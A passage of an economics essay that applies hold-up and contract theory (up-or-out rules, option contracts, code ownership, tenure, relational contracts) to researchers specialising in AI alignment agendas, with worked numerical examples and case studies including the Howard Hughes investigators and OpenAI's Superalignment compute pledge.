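Suppose the organization otherwise pays her only what her skill would earn elsewhere. Without the prospect of promotion, she would study for three months. Continuing to 7.2 months would leave her 4.2²/2 ≈ 8.8 units worse off before counting the raise. A 60 percent chance of the 16-unit raise has an expected value of 9.6 units, so she continues.

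A larger raise could make her study less. With a raise of 24 units, the organization wouldn't promote her before she had 9.2 months of depth. Reaching that level would cost her 19.2 units for an expected gain of 14.4, so she would stop at three months.

The two jobs also have to be different enough. If a month of depth were worth only one unit more in the leader's post, the organization would not promote anyone with less than 28.8 months. Research organizations often have this problem, since a senior researcher may do much the same work as a junior one. Small teams have another problem, because if six people have an equal chance at one post, each person's expected raise is only 1.6 units.

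An up-or-out rule can encourage workers to invest in skills even when the jobs are identical. The employer must either promote a worker by a fixed date or dismiss her, so it can't keep a skilled worker at low pay by pretending that she isn't good enough for promotion. Kahn and Huberman (1988) show in *Two-sided Uncertainty and "Up-or-Out" Contracts* that this can give her a reason to invest. For example, suppose Mira's organization must either pay her 72 units for her agenda skill or let her go. After *x* months of study, her skill is worth 10*x* units to the organization, so it keeps her only if she has studied for at least 7.2 months. She therefore studies for at least that long.

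She would then receive the whole joint gain of 25.9 units, and the organization would want its share in advance, through a starting salary 10.7 to 12.9 units lower. Once it pays her 72 units, it makes no profit on her skill, so it would have a reason to dismiss her if it found even a slightly better use for the computers she uses.

The rule can also waste skill. If the organization dismisses Mira for falling just short, with seven months of depth, she loses 49 units of specific surplus that a continuing agenda could have used. Both sides would prefer that she stay at a lower salary. But if researchers expect such a deal, the threat of dismissal no longer gives them a reason to study.

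For similar reasons, Ghosh and Waldman (2009), in *Standard Promotion Practices versus Up-or-Out Contracts*, predict that firms will use up-or-out rules where specific skill is least important. In their model, other employers can't see a worker's ability directly and treat a promotion as evidence of it. A promotion therefore raises her outside offers, which her employer has to match, so it promotes too few people. An up-or-out rule leads the employer to promote more, but it loses the specific skill of everyone it dismisses. That loss is small if most of what those workers know is useful elsewhere.

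Ghosh and Waldman argue that universities and large law firms fit their prediction. A professor who changes universities does much the same teaching and research, and law firms used up-or-out rules when much of their work was routine. They also cite Elizabeth Gorman's study, based on a 1996–97 directory of legal employers, which found that firms with more complex work were less likely to use up-or-out rules. Gorman thinks complex work requires more firm-specific skill, but the study didn't measure that skill directly, and Ghosh and Waldman treat the result as suggestive. They also cite a laboratory experiment that supports Kahn and Huberman's account, although ordinary promotion did better than that theory predicts.

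The disagreement matters less if several organizations pursue Mira's agenda, because she can take her skill to another one if she is dismissed. The rule may also give her new employer useful information, since a decision to retain someone can signal her productivity to other firms (Waldman 1990, *Up-or-Out Contracts*). If only one organization pursues the agenda, an up-or-out rule gives her a strong reason to study, but a mistaken dismissal wastes most of what she has learned.

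### Option contracts

An option contract sets a price in advance and lets one side decide whether the transaction takes place. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) shows that such a contract can solve the hold-up problem if a court can verify delivery. In the paper's version, the seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on that decision.

Who decides whether to use the work becomes important when the investment benefits the buyer, as Mira's study benefits her organization. *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities* (Watson and Wignall, 2010) compares examples in which the buyer or the seller makes that decision. In one, a design firm creates a logo for a client, who decides whether to put it on a website. In the other, an advertising agency designs a poster and decides whether to mount it on one of its own billboards.

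Suppose Mira could spend 30 units of effort learning enough to build a tool that monitors AI models. If the agenda continues, the tool is worth 80 units to her organization. If she skimps on the learning, the tool is worth nothing. Without a contract, she expects a 60 percent chance of receiving half of the 80 units. That averages 24 units, which is less than the effort she would spend, so she doesn't build the tool.

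Now the organization agrees to pay 60 units if it runs the tool on its models. It will run a tool that works, because that tool is worth 80 units to it, and it won't run one that doesn't. Mira expects 0.6 × 60 = 36 units for an effort of 30, and the organization expects a gain of 0.6 × (80 − 60) = 12 units.

If Mira, rather than the organization, decided on delivery, she would deliver a useless tool at any positive price. A price of zero would remove that incentive, but she would then have to bargain for her reward and could again expect at most 24 units. The option therefore works only if the organization decides.

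In Watson and Wignall's model, an option with no expiry date makes it harder for the buyer (here, the organization) to refuse the tool at first and negotiate a lower price later, because the price remains due whenever the buyer uses the tool. The simplest contract of this kind can still lead to two different outcomes, depending on what each side expects, but Watson and Wignall show that terms that change over time can secure the better one.

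People may also respond to contracts for reasons that these models leave out. In the published version of *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) report an experiment with 960 participants in which investments directly benefited the other party. They expected from standard theory that contracts would be useless in this case unless the parties could rule out renegotiation, but option contracts still raised investment significantly. One possible reason is that the parties treat the original terms as a standard of fairness and resent a worse deal. Another experiment, reported in *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012), gives this idea some support, because an initial contract made a large difference to later renegotiation.

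A court would have to verify that the organization was using Mira's tool. This is harder than verifying the use of a new logo on a website, because few outsiders can see which monitoring software runs inside an AI company. The organization could also have an engineer rewrite the tool and claim that the new version didn't draw on Mira's work. An auditor with access to the organization's systems could more easily check whether it was using the tool than whether a rewrite was based on it. Much of what a researcher contributes, such as advice against a bad experiment, never becomes a product that anyone could put a price on.

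### Ownership of code and the right to leave with an agenda

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked who should own assets when contracts have gaps. An owner can keep using an asset when negotiations fail, so ownership improves her position in any dispute that the contract doesn't cover. Mira's most important assets are her code, experimental records and unpublished notes. If the organization owns them, she can take only what she remembers when she leaves.

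If she could take them with her, she might restart the agenda at a university. Suppose this raises the value of a month of depth elsewhere from 3 units to 6, so that λ is 0.6. She then studies for

10[0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4] = 7.2 months.

But 7.2 is no longer the best depth. Her skill now loses less value when the organization stops the agenda, so the best depth rises to

10[0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4] = 8.4 months.

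The gap narrows from 2.1 months to 1.2, and the joint loss falls from 2.2 units to 0.7. The organization has a reason to object, though, because Mira's stronger bargaining position reduces its expected gain from 10.7 units to 8.6. Her gain roughly doubles to 25.9. As with cost sharing, she could compensate the organization by accepting a lower starting salary.

If Mira owned the code outright, the organization would also have less reason to improve it. Suppose its engineers can adapt the code to its own computers, each month of their work adds 5 units if the agenda continues, and the cost rises as it does for Mira's study. If the organization owned the code, it would expect to collect 3 units per month and would assign three months of work. If it needed Mira's permission to use the code, it would expect half as much and assign a month and a half. The loss of about 1.1 units is small compared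 with the 10.8 units of joint gain from the higher outside share. Ownership by Mira would do more harm than good only if a month of the engineers' work added more than about 15.5 units.

Unlike with a printing press, both sides can keep a working copy of code. A license that lets Mira and the organization each use the code without the other's permission would preserve the engineers' incentives as well as hers. The organization would lose exclusive use, which may matter a great deal if the code reveals a dangerous technique or works only with an unreleased model. The license would also do little for Mira if the research needed computing power that she couldn't get elsewhere.

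A court can verify a license and check who has a copy of the files, but unwritten ideas are much harder to assign to either party. Rights to the work are easier to settle when a researcher joins than when the agenda is about to close. When MIRI considered making its agent foundations team independent, a clause agreed years earlier could have helped by specifying who would keep the notes, the code and the project's name.

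### Protection that weakens the incentive to learn

Promising Mira a minimum wage to protect her from hold-up can leave her with no reason to study. *Discretionary Acquisition of Firm-Specific Human Capital under Non-verifiable Performance* (Akhmedov and Suvorov, 2014) models an employer that has all the bargaining power but can't see what rival employers offer. The employer pays a skilled worker more because it would lose more if she left.

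In a simple case of this model, Mira's outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. She is worth 40 units to her employer if she is untrained and 60 if she studies. The employer profits most by offering half of what she is worth to it, so it offers 20 units if she is untrained and 30 if she is trained. She takes the better of the wage and the outside offer, so she expects 52 units untrained and 54.5 trained. She studies if studying costs her less than the difference of 2.5 units.

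If the employer has promised Mira at least 40 units, she expects 58 whether or not she studies, because the employer has no reason to pay more than the minimum, so she learns nothing. The promise does prevent wasteful departures. Without it, an untrained Mira would leave for an offer of 25 although she is worth 40 where she is. Akhmedov and Suvorov conclude that such a promise is valuable only when the return on learning is low. Attaching a higher wage to a leader's post avoids the problem, because Mira has to become useful in that post to get the higher wage.

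Kessler and Lülfesmann show that general training can protect an employer's spending on specific skills. In their model, a worker gets either half of what she produces or her outside wage, whichever is higher. If her general skill is worth 30 units and her specific skill 40, she gets half of 70, or 35, because that exceeds her outside wage of 30. She also takes half of the return on any further specific training. If her general skill is worth 50, she gets her outside wage of 50, because half of 90 is only 45. The employer then keeps the whole return on further specific training, so it has a strong incentive to provide it.

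This protects the organization's investment but not Mira's. Once her outside wage determines her pay, another month she spends studying the agenda brings her only the 3 units it is worth elsewhere, so she would stop at three months.

The effect disappears under the rule in Mira's main example, where she gets her outside value plus half of the specific surplus. According to Kessler and Lülfesmann, the right rule depends on what she can do during a dispute. If she can work for someone else for a month and then resume negotiations, each extra dollar of her outside wage adds a dollar to her pay. If leaving is final, her outside wage only sets a minimum for her pay. They think the evidence from experiments and British manufacturing favors a rule under which an extra dollar of outside wage adds less than a dollar to her pay. An organization that teaches its researchers engineering to make their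 agenda skills more secure could therefore make those skills less secure.

### Protecting both sides at once

Mira's organization also invests in her agenda by building software and training her colleagues. *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets* warns that specific investments are hard to protect by contract when both sides make them, and the law of damages shows why. In Edlin and Reichelstein's model, the side that breaks the contract gets no breach subsidy on its own investment. If the organization has to compensate Mira for closing the agenda, it gets nothing back for the software it built, so a contract generally can't give both sides the right incentive to invest.

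Specific performance can protect both sides' investments, but only if the two sides always divide the gains from renegotiation in the same proportions and their investments affect costs and values in a suitably separate way. MacLeod and Malcomson propose another solution, a price that follows changing conditions closely enough that neither side needs to renegotiate. A long-term coal contract can do this by following an index of fuel prices, but nobody publishes a similar index for the value of interpretability research.

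The table compares the remedies for Mira's investment alone. It measures each joint loss against the best depth in the same row, so the guarantee has a large loss even though it raises the total gain.

| Remedy | Months she studies | Best depth | Joint loss (units) | What an outsider must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 | Nothing |
| Fixed severance, closures as frequent as before | 5.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 | That the agenda ended, and who ended it |
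| Guarantee that raises *s* to 0.8 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 3.9 | Continued staff and computing time |
| Compensation for her own lost return | 6.5 | 7.2 | 0.2 | Her depth and what it would have earned |
| Compensation, and she keeps the whole surplus | 10 | 7.2 | 3.9 | Her depth and its full value |
| Organization bears 29 percent of the learning cost | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | Her depth |
| Right to take the agenda elsewhere (λ = 0.6) | 7.2 | 8.4 | 0.7 | The license and copies of the files |
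| Promotion with a well-chosen raise | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | Job title and salary |
| Up-or-out rule with a well-chosen salary | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | Salary, deadline and dismissal |

Combining remedies can lead to too much study. If the organization compensated Mira for her lost return and also bore 29 percent of the cost, she would study for 6.5/0.71, or about 9.2 months. The joint loss would be about 2 units, nearly as large as with no protection. The right cost share depends on the contract's other terms. If she could already take the agenda elsewhere, the organization would need to bear only 14 percent.

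## Long-term promises to researchers and what they cost

Organizations also make looser promises than the contracts described so far, such as tenure, a ten-year fellowship or a public pledge to support a line of research. These promises affect how much Mira learns only if she believes them while she is still studying. If her organization decides never to close a promising agenda and she believes it, she and the organization together gain about 2.9 units, as they would with a written guarantee. If she doesn't believe it, she studies only as long as before, and they gain only about 0.7 units from avoiding needless closures.

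### Promises to people and promises to agendas

A university that grants tenure promises to employ a professor until she retires, but not that her subject will keep its laboratory, students or grants. Like fixed severance, job security would lead Mira to study longer only if she dislikes risk. It also can't make a skill valuable after the work that used it has ended.

It can preserve part of a skill's value if the researcher is able to continue alone. Suppose Mira had a fellowship that let her carry on with the agenda's mathematics after her organization dropped it, and that a month of depth would then be worth 5 units instead of 3. She would also bargain from a stronger position while the agenda ran, collecting 7.5 units a month instead of 6.5. She would study for

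0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.5 months,

and the best depth would be 8. A specialist in sparse autoencoders would get less from the same fellowship, because she also needs computing time.

A promise to continue an agenda can still leave Mira unprotected, because the organization can keep the agenda and replace her. If the agenda has an 80 percent chance of continuing, but she sees a 25 percent chance of losing her place on it even if it does, her chance of using the skill is still 60 percent.

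### Tolerating early failure

The best-known economic argument for long-term promises is about risky research more than specialized skills. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker who chooses in each of two periods between a proven method and a new one that may turn out better or worse.

For example, suppose the proven method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 50 percent chance of being good, meaning it succeeds four times in five, and a 50 percent chance of never working. A researcher who tries it has only a 40 percent chance of success in the first year. But if it works, she knows it is good and can use it again, and if it fails, she can return to the proven method.

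| | Proven method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 50% | 40% |
| Expected successes in two years if funding continues after a failure | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Expected successes in two years if a first failure ends the funding | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The new method is worth trying only if the researcher can keep her grant after a bad first year. A funder who ends grants after one failure therefore gives her a reason to choose the proven method, even though both would do better if she tried the new one.

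Pay also matters. In Manso's model, an employer who wants a worker to explore a new method pays nothing for a success in the first period, because the proven method is more likely to produce one. The employer pays for two successes in a row, which in this example happen 32 percent of the time with the new method and 25 percent with the old. The employer also pays a worker who recovers from an early failure, and she earns more than one who succeeds at first and then fails. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may even reward the failure itself.

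These terms require a long-term commitment. With a series of short contracts, the employer can't hold back the reward until later results show which method the worker used. Encouraging exploration then costs more and is sometimes impossible. The employer may also have to promise to keep people whom it will later want to dismiss. Manso suggests that tenure, or a reputation for tolerating failure, can make such a promise believable.

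But the threat of dismissal also discourages idleness. Manso finds that when idleness is the greater danger, an employer should dismiss people more readily than the value of their future work would justify.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* describes a laboratory test of this kind of pay scheme, in which people ran a lemonade stand, and reports that they explored more when the scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80 percent of people on this scheme ended with the best location, compared with 60 percent on a fixed wage and 40 percent on ordinary performance pay. The task did not require months of study, so this is evidence about exploring, not specializing.

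### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, which involved altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He recalled that his funding would have ended if he hadn't obtained strong results in time.

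Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether more scientists take such risks when their funder is patient. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that funds "people, not projects." Most of its investigators received five-year appointments, which it usually renewed at least once. They could abandon an unpromising line of work without asking permission, and the first review was lenient. By contrast, the standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a project the applicant had planned in detail, often after getting preliminary results.

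Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They chose as a comparison group 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in similar fields but still had to win grants elsewhere, especially from the NIH. They dropped 49 scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled Hughes investigators in their earlier hit papers, funding and other characteristics, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

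By this method, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent. The effect was larger for highly cited papers, with 55 percent more in the top 5 percent for their year and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less, relative to other papers of the same year, than anything they had written before their appointment.

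The main difficulty is selection. The institute chose these scientists because it expected great things of them, and Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the people it narrowly rejected. Weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the data. If the committee could recognize scientists who were about to branch out, some of the increase would have happened without the appointment. The additional failures count somewhat against this explanation, because a committee that only picked the most talented people should have seen fewer failures. The timing may also count against it, because the two groups had similar trends before the appointments and for about three years afterwards, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five.

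A second possible explanation is that Hughes investigators had generous budgets. They published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The comparison therefore doesn't show that patience alone would have worked, or that a funder with a fixed budget would get more papers by giving longer grants to fewer people.

Nor did Hughes investigators have anything like a guarantee. The institute ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the remaining ones at the second. An investigator's chance of passing both was

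0.845 × 0.717 = 0.61,

almost the same as Mira's chance that her agenda continues. An investigator who lost her appointment still received two years of reduced funding while she looked for other support.

The study is weaker evidence about how deeply scientists invest in their skills. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subject keywords on each scientist's papers before and after 1995, and found about 10 percent less overlap for Hughes investigators than for the comparison group. Patient funding seems to have encouraged the investigators to change direction, which can mean abandoning old skills, but they may have learned new ones just as thoroughly. Azoulay and colleagues also asked eight current and former investigators whether they had needed time to retool. The idea made sense to them, though some had started new projects at once and others had waited until their first renewal.

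### Research before and after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. It compared each person's publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after.

Publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure. They then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that grants and large teams help explain the difference, because a professor with a laboratory still has students to supervise and funders to satisfy. Agent foundations probably resembles mathematics more than biology in this respect.

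About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third abandoned an old one. Nearly all kept at least one earlier topic. But in every discipline, the number of papers on pre-tenure topics rose before tenure and fell afterwards. In the laboratory fields, new topics made up for the decline.

This is a risk for an agenda that depends on one specialist, because the university has protected her job and she may use that security to work on something else. Some decline would appear around any date in a career, though, because topics run out and people move to new ones. The papers on new topics also did better than later papers on old ones, so switching topics may often have been the right choice.

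After tenure, the academics' work combined earlier research in more unusual ways, but a smaller share of it was among the most cited 5 percent of papers from its field and year. Manso's argument would lead us to expect this if tenure makes people more willing to take risks. However, the share of unusual papers rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure, so age or seniority could account for much of the increase. The break in publication rates is harder to explain by age or seniority, because it came at tenure whether people were 6 or 14 years past their doctorates, and similar researchers in Europe or in government laboratories had no such break. Tripodi and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as correlations. Their main sample also leaves out everyone who was refused tenure, including people who learned a difficult specialty and never got to use it.

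### When an organization keeps its word

Courts enforce tenure, but they rarely enforce a director's assurance that she believes in an agenda. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies informal agreements that people keep because they value their future relationship. An organization keeps such a promise if it would lose more from future distrust than it would gain by breaking it today.

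Suppose an organization could gain 100 units at once by giving its alignment team's computers to a product team. If it keeps its promise, researchers go on trusting it, and it gains 30 units a year, starting next year, because it attracts better people and they study more. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a unit due in one year is worth to the organization now. The future value of trust is then

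30δ + 30δ² + 30δ³ + … = 30δ/(1 − δ).

At a discount factor of 0.8, trust is worth 120 units, which is enough for the organization to keep its promise, but at 0.7 it is worth only 70, so the organization breaks the promise. The organization is indifferent between the two at a discount factor of about 0.77.

This sum counts every future year, but an organization may plan for only a few:

| Years the organization looks ahead | Value of trust at δ = 0.8 | Value of trust at δ = 0.7 |
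|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 36 |
| 5 | 81 | 58 |
| 10 | 107 | 68 |
| No limit | 120 | 70 |

Even at 0.8, the organization has to look nine years ahead before keeping its word is worth more than breaking it. A perfectly patient organization that expected the next three years to settle everything would count only 90 units and break the promise. If everyone knows when the relationship will end, trust can break down before then. The organization has nothing to lose by breaking its word in the last year, so nobody trusts it then. That removes its reason to keep its word the year before, and so on.

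Short horizons are common in alignment research, where many people expect very capable AI within a few years. An organization can care a great deal about safety and still be unable to make a believable ten-year promise because it sincerely holds this belief. Staff turnover has a similar effect. If a director with a discount factor of 0.8 has a one-in-eight chance of leaving each year, and doesn't care about the organization's reputation after she leaves, her effective discount factor is 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7.

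The gain from breaking the promise also varies. If computing power becomes scarce and that gain rises to 150 units, a discount factor of 0.8 is no longer high enough to sustain the promise, even though this is when the researchers need it most.

Finally, people have to notice when the organization breaks its word. Gibbons and Henderson (2011), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, argue that an informal agreement has to be clear as well as credible, and that clarity may take longer to develop. If a promise is so vague that the organization loses only half of its researchers' trust when it breaks it, the loss is 15 units a year. At a discount factor of 0.8, that loss has a present value of 60 units, much less than the 100 the organization gains by breaking the promise.

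### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Shapira noted that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the goal was to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

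The team lasted about ten months. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI reassessed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one person told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

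OODA Loop reports a similar account from a team member, who may be one of Kahn's sources. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent.

Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after this, and that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing budget. One source said the trouble had been there from the beginning.

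Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its wider research. By late August, at least eight more researchers had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders (Fortune, 2024).

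OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Later in 2024, it said that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping the pledge.

The wording makes it hard to settle who is right. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20 percent. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the promise could mean 20 units every year, and the team should have received about 17 in its first ten months. It could also mean 20 units in total, which would come to about 4 in those ten months if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI could instead supply 1 unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the last, it owed the team less than 1 unit by the time the team ended. The reported shortage would clearly breach the promise on the first reading but might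 not on the last. However, once OpenAI had disbanded the team, it could honor the last reading only by giving the computing power to other safety researchers.

OpenAI's exit agreements also weakened reputation as a check on the company. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticize the company and risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it was changing its paperwork. Even an unenforced threat can keep former employees from warning applicants. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity.

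The team members kept their jobs, at least at first, when their shared project ended. A promise to employ them would therefore have been kept without protecting anything they had learned only for Superalignment. Nobody measured whether the broken or misunderstood pledge made later recruits learn less. The episode is better evidence about what a believable promise needs. If the pledge had stated an amount of computing for each quarter, the team could have checked its quarterly computing budget against it.

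### The cost of agendas that should have stopped

A funder's promise to continue an agenda can keep it going after it has failed. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) explain why funders have trouble stopping bad projects even without such a promise.

In their model, a funder can't tell at first which projects are good. Suppose each year of a project costs $1 million. A good project finishes in one year and earns a profit. A poor one has returned nothing after a year, but will return $1.3 million if the funder spends a second million. The funder should never have started the poor project, since it costs $2 million in total. But once the first million is spent, it makes sense to spend another to get $1.3 million back. People with poor projects expect the funder to do this, so they apply.

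Dewatripont and Maskin show that splitting the money between two funders can make a threat to stop funding believable. The first funder can increase a project's value by supervising it closely. If a second funder has to supply the $1 million for the second year, it will want part of the return, so the first has less reason to supervise well. Suppose a poor project would then return only $0.9 million. Nobody would pay $1 million to continue it, so people with poor projects would no longer apply.

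Some excellent projects need two years. When funding is split among many small funders, capable people have trouble paying for the second year, so they choose quicker and less valuable projects. A field with many small grants may therefore be good at stopping bad agendas but struggle to support slow ones, including those that take a long time to learn.

Mira's own learning also creates pressure to continue the research, but a guarantee obliges the organization to continue even when the research is worth nothing.

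There is a 20 percent chance that early results show Mira's method doesn't work. If continuing anyway would waste computing and staff time worth 20 units, a guarantee that covered failed research as well as promising research would waste 4 units on average. Protecting promising work gains only about 2.9 units, so Mira and the organization would be about 1.1 units worse off than with no guarantee. The guarantee is worthwhile only if continuing failed research wastes less than about 15 units.

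### Limiting the price

A fixed review date is the simplest limit. The organization promises to continue until that date, then decides again. If bad news is equally likely to come at any point in the term, a failed agenda continues for half the term on average. In Mira's case, if the term is as long as she needs, the waste falls from 4 units to about 2, which makes the guarantee worthwhile.

The review date affects what people learn. Someone who learns a skill at the start of a five-year term can count on using it for most of the term, but someone who starts learning a month before the review can't count on using it at all. As the date approaches, researchers may therefore turn to general skills or to papers that will impress the reviewers. Hughes reduced the temptation to write for reviewers by asking investigators to submit only their five best papers from the previous five years. Because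 the first review was lenient, many investigators could plan for nearly ten years.

A wind-down period costs less, because it begins only after the decision to stop. Suppose Mira would use her skill over four years, and the organization promised to keep the agenda going for one more year after announcing its closure. If the agenda was still promising, she would collect the full return on her skill for a quarter of the time she had planned on. She would study for

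0.6 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 3.875 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.3 months,

only slightly more than 5.1. The waste on failed research would be about 1 unit on average. A wind-down is thus a weak reason to specialize, but it has practical benefits that the calculation omits. A researcher in Abram Demski's position could finish and publish her work before she had to look for jobs and grants. The organization could limit the waste by letting her spend the year on the parts worth saving.

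Published stopping criteria can help show whether an agenda has failed or only become inconvenient. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders suggests a possible criterion. Before starting, a team could agree to stop if a simple linear probe matched its method on five practical tasks. An outsider could check the result, and a company that wanted the computers for something else couldn't pretend that the research had failed. Agent foundations would be harder to judge this way. MIRI stopped because of the pace of AI progress, so a criterion would have needed an agreed forecast of that progress.

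A badly chosen criterion for stopping agendas can do as much harm as having no protection. If a test stopped every failed agenda but also one promising agenda in ten, it would cancel the entire 2.9-unit gain that Mira and her organization get from a guarantee. Manso's argument gives a reason to expect such mistakes, since a good new method often does worse than the old one at first. A stopping rule should therefore apply late enough that an early failure doesn't end the agenda. People who know the test may also work toward passing it.

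Giving the money to a third party reduces the gain from breaking a promise. In the earlier example, the organization could take back resources worth 100 units. If a trustee already held 40 of them, the organization could take back only 60, so it would keep its promise even at a discount factor of 0.7. A foundation can easily place several years of salaries in a separate account. Computing power is harder to set aside, but a company could prepay an outside provider for time that only the team may use.

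The trustee's instructions matter more than its identity. If the trustee must pay until the research meets a stopping criterion, it protects researchers from the funder changing its mind. If it can refuse the next payment, it is closer to Dewatripont and Maskin's second funder and makes research easier to stop, including slow but valuable work. A trustee with no expertise can apply a clear rule, but under a vague pledge like OpenAI's it would have to guess how much to release each quarter.

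Hughes's other way to keep failed work from dragging on was to let the investigator decide whether to stop. Someone with secure funding can drop a failed method and move to a better one without losing her salary. She also considers the value her specialized skills would lose, which her organization tends to ignore. But she may ignore what others could do with the resources. Mira, for example, would continue even if the alternative use was worth 50 units, well above her specific surplus of 35.7. This risk is tolerable when a biologist controls one laboratory but serious when an alignment team controls a large part of a company's computers.
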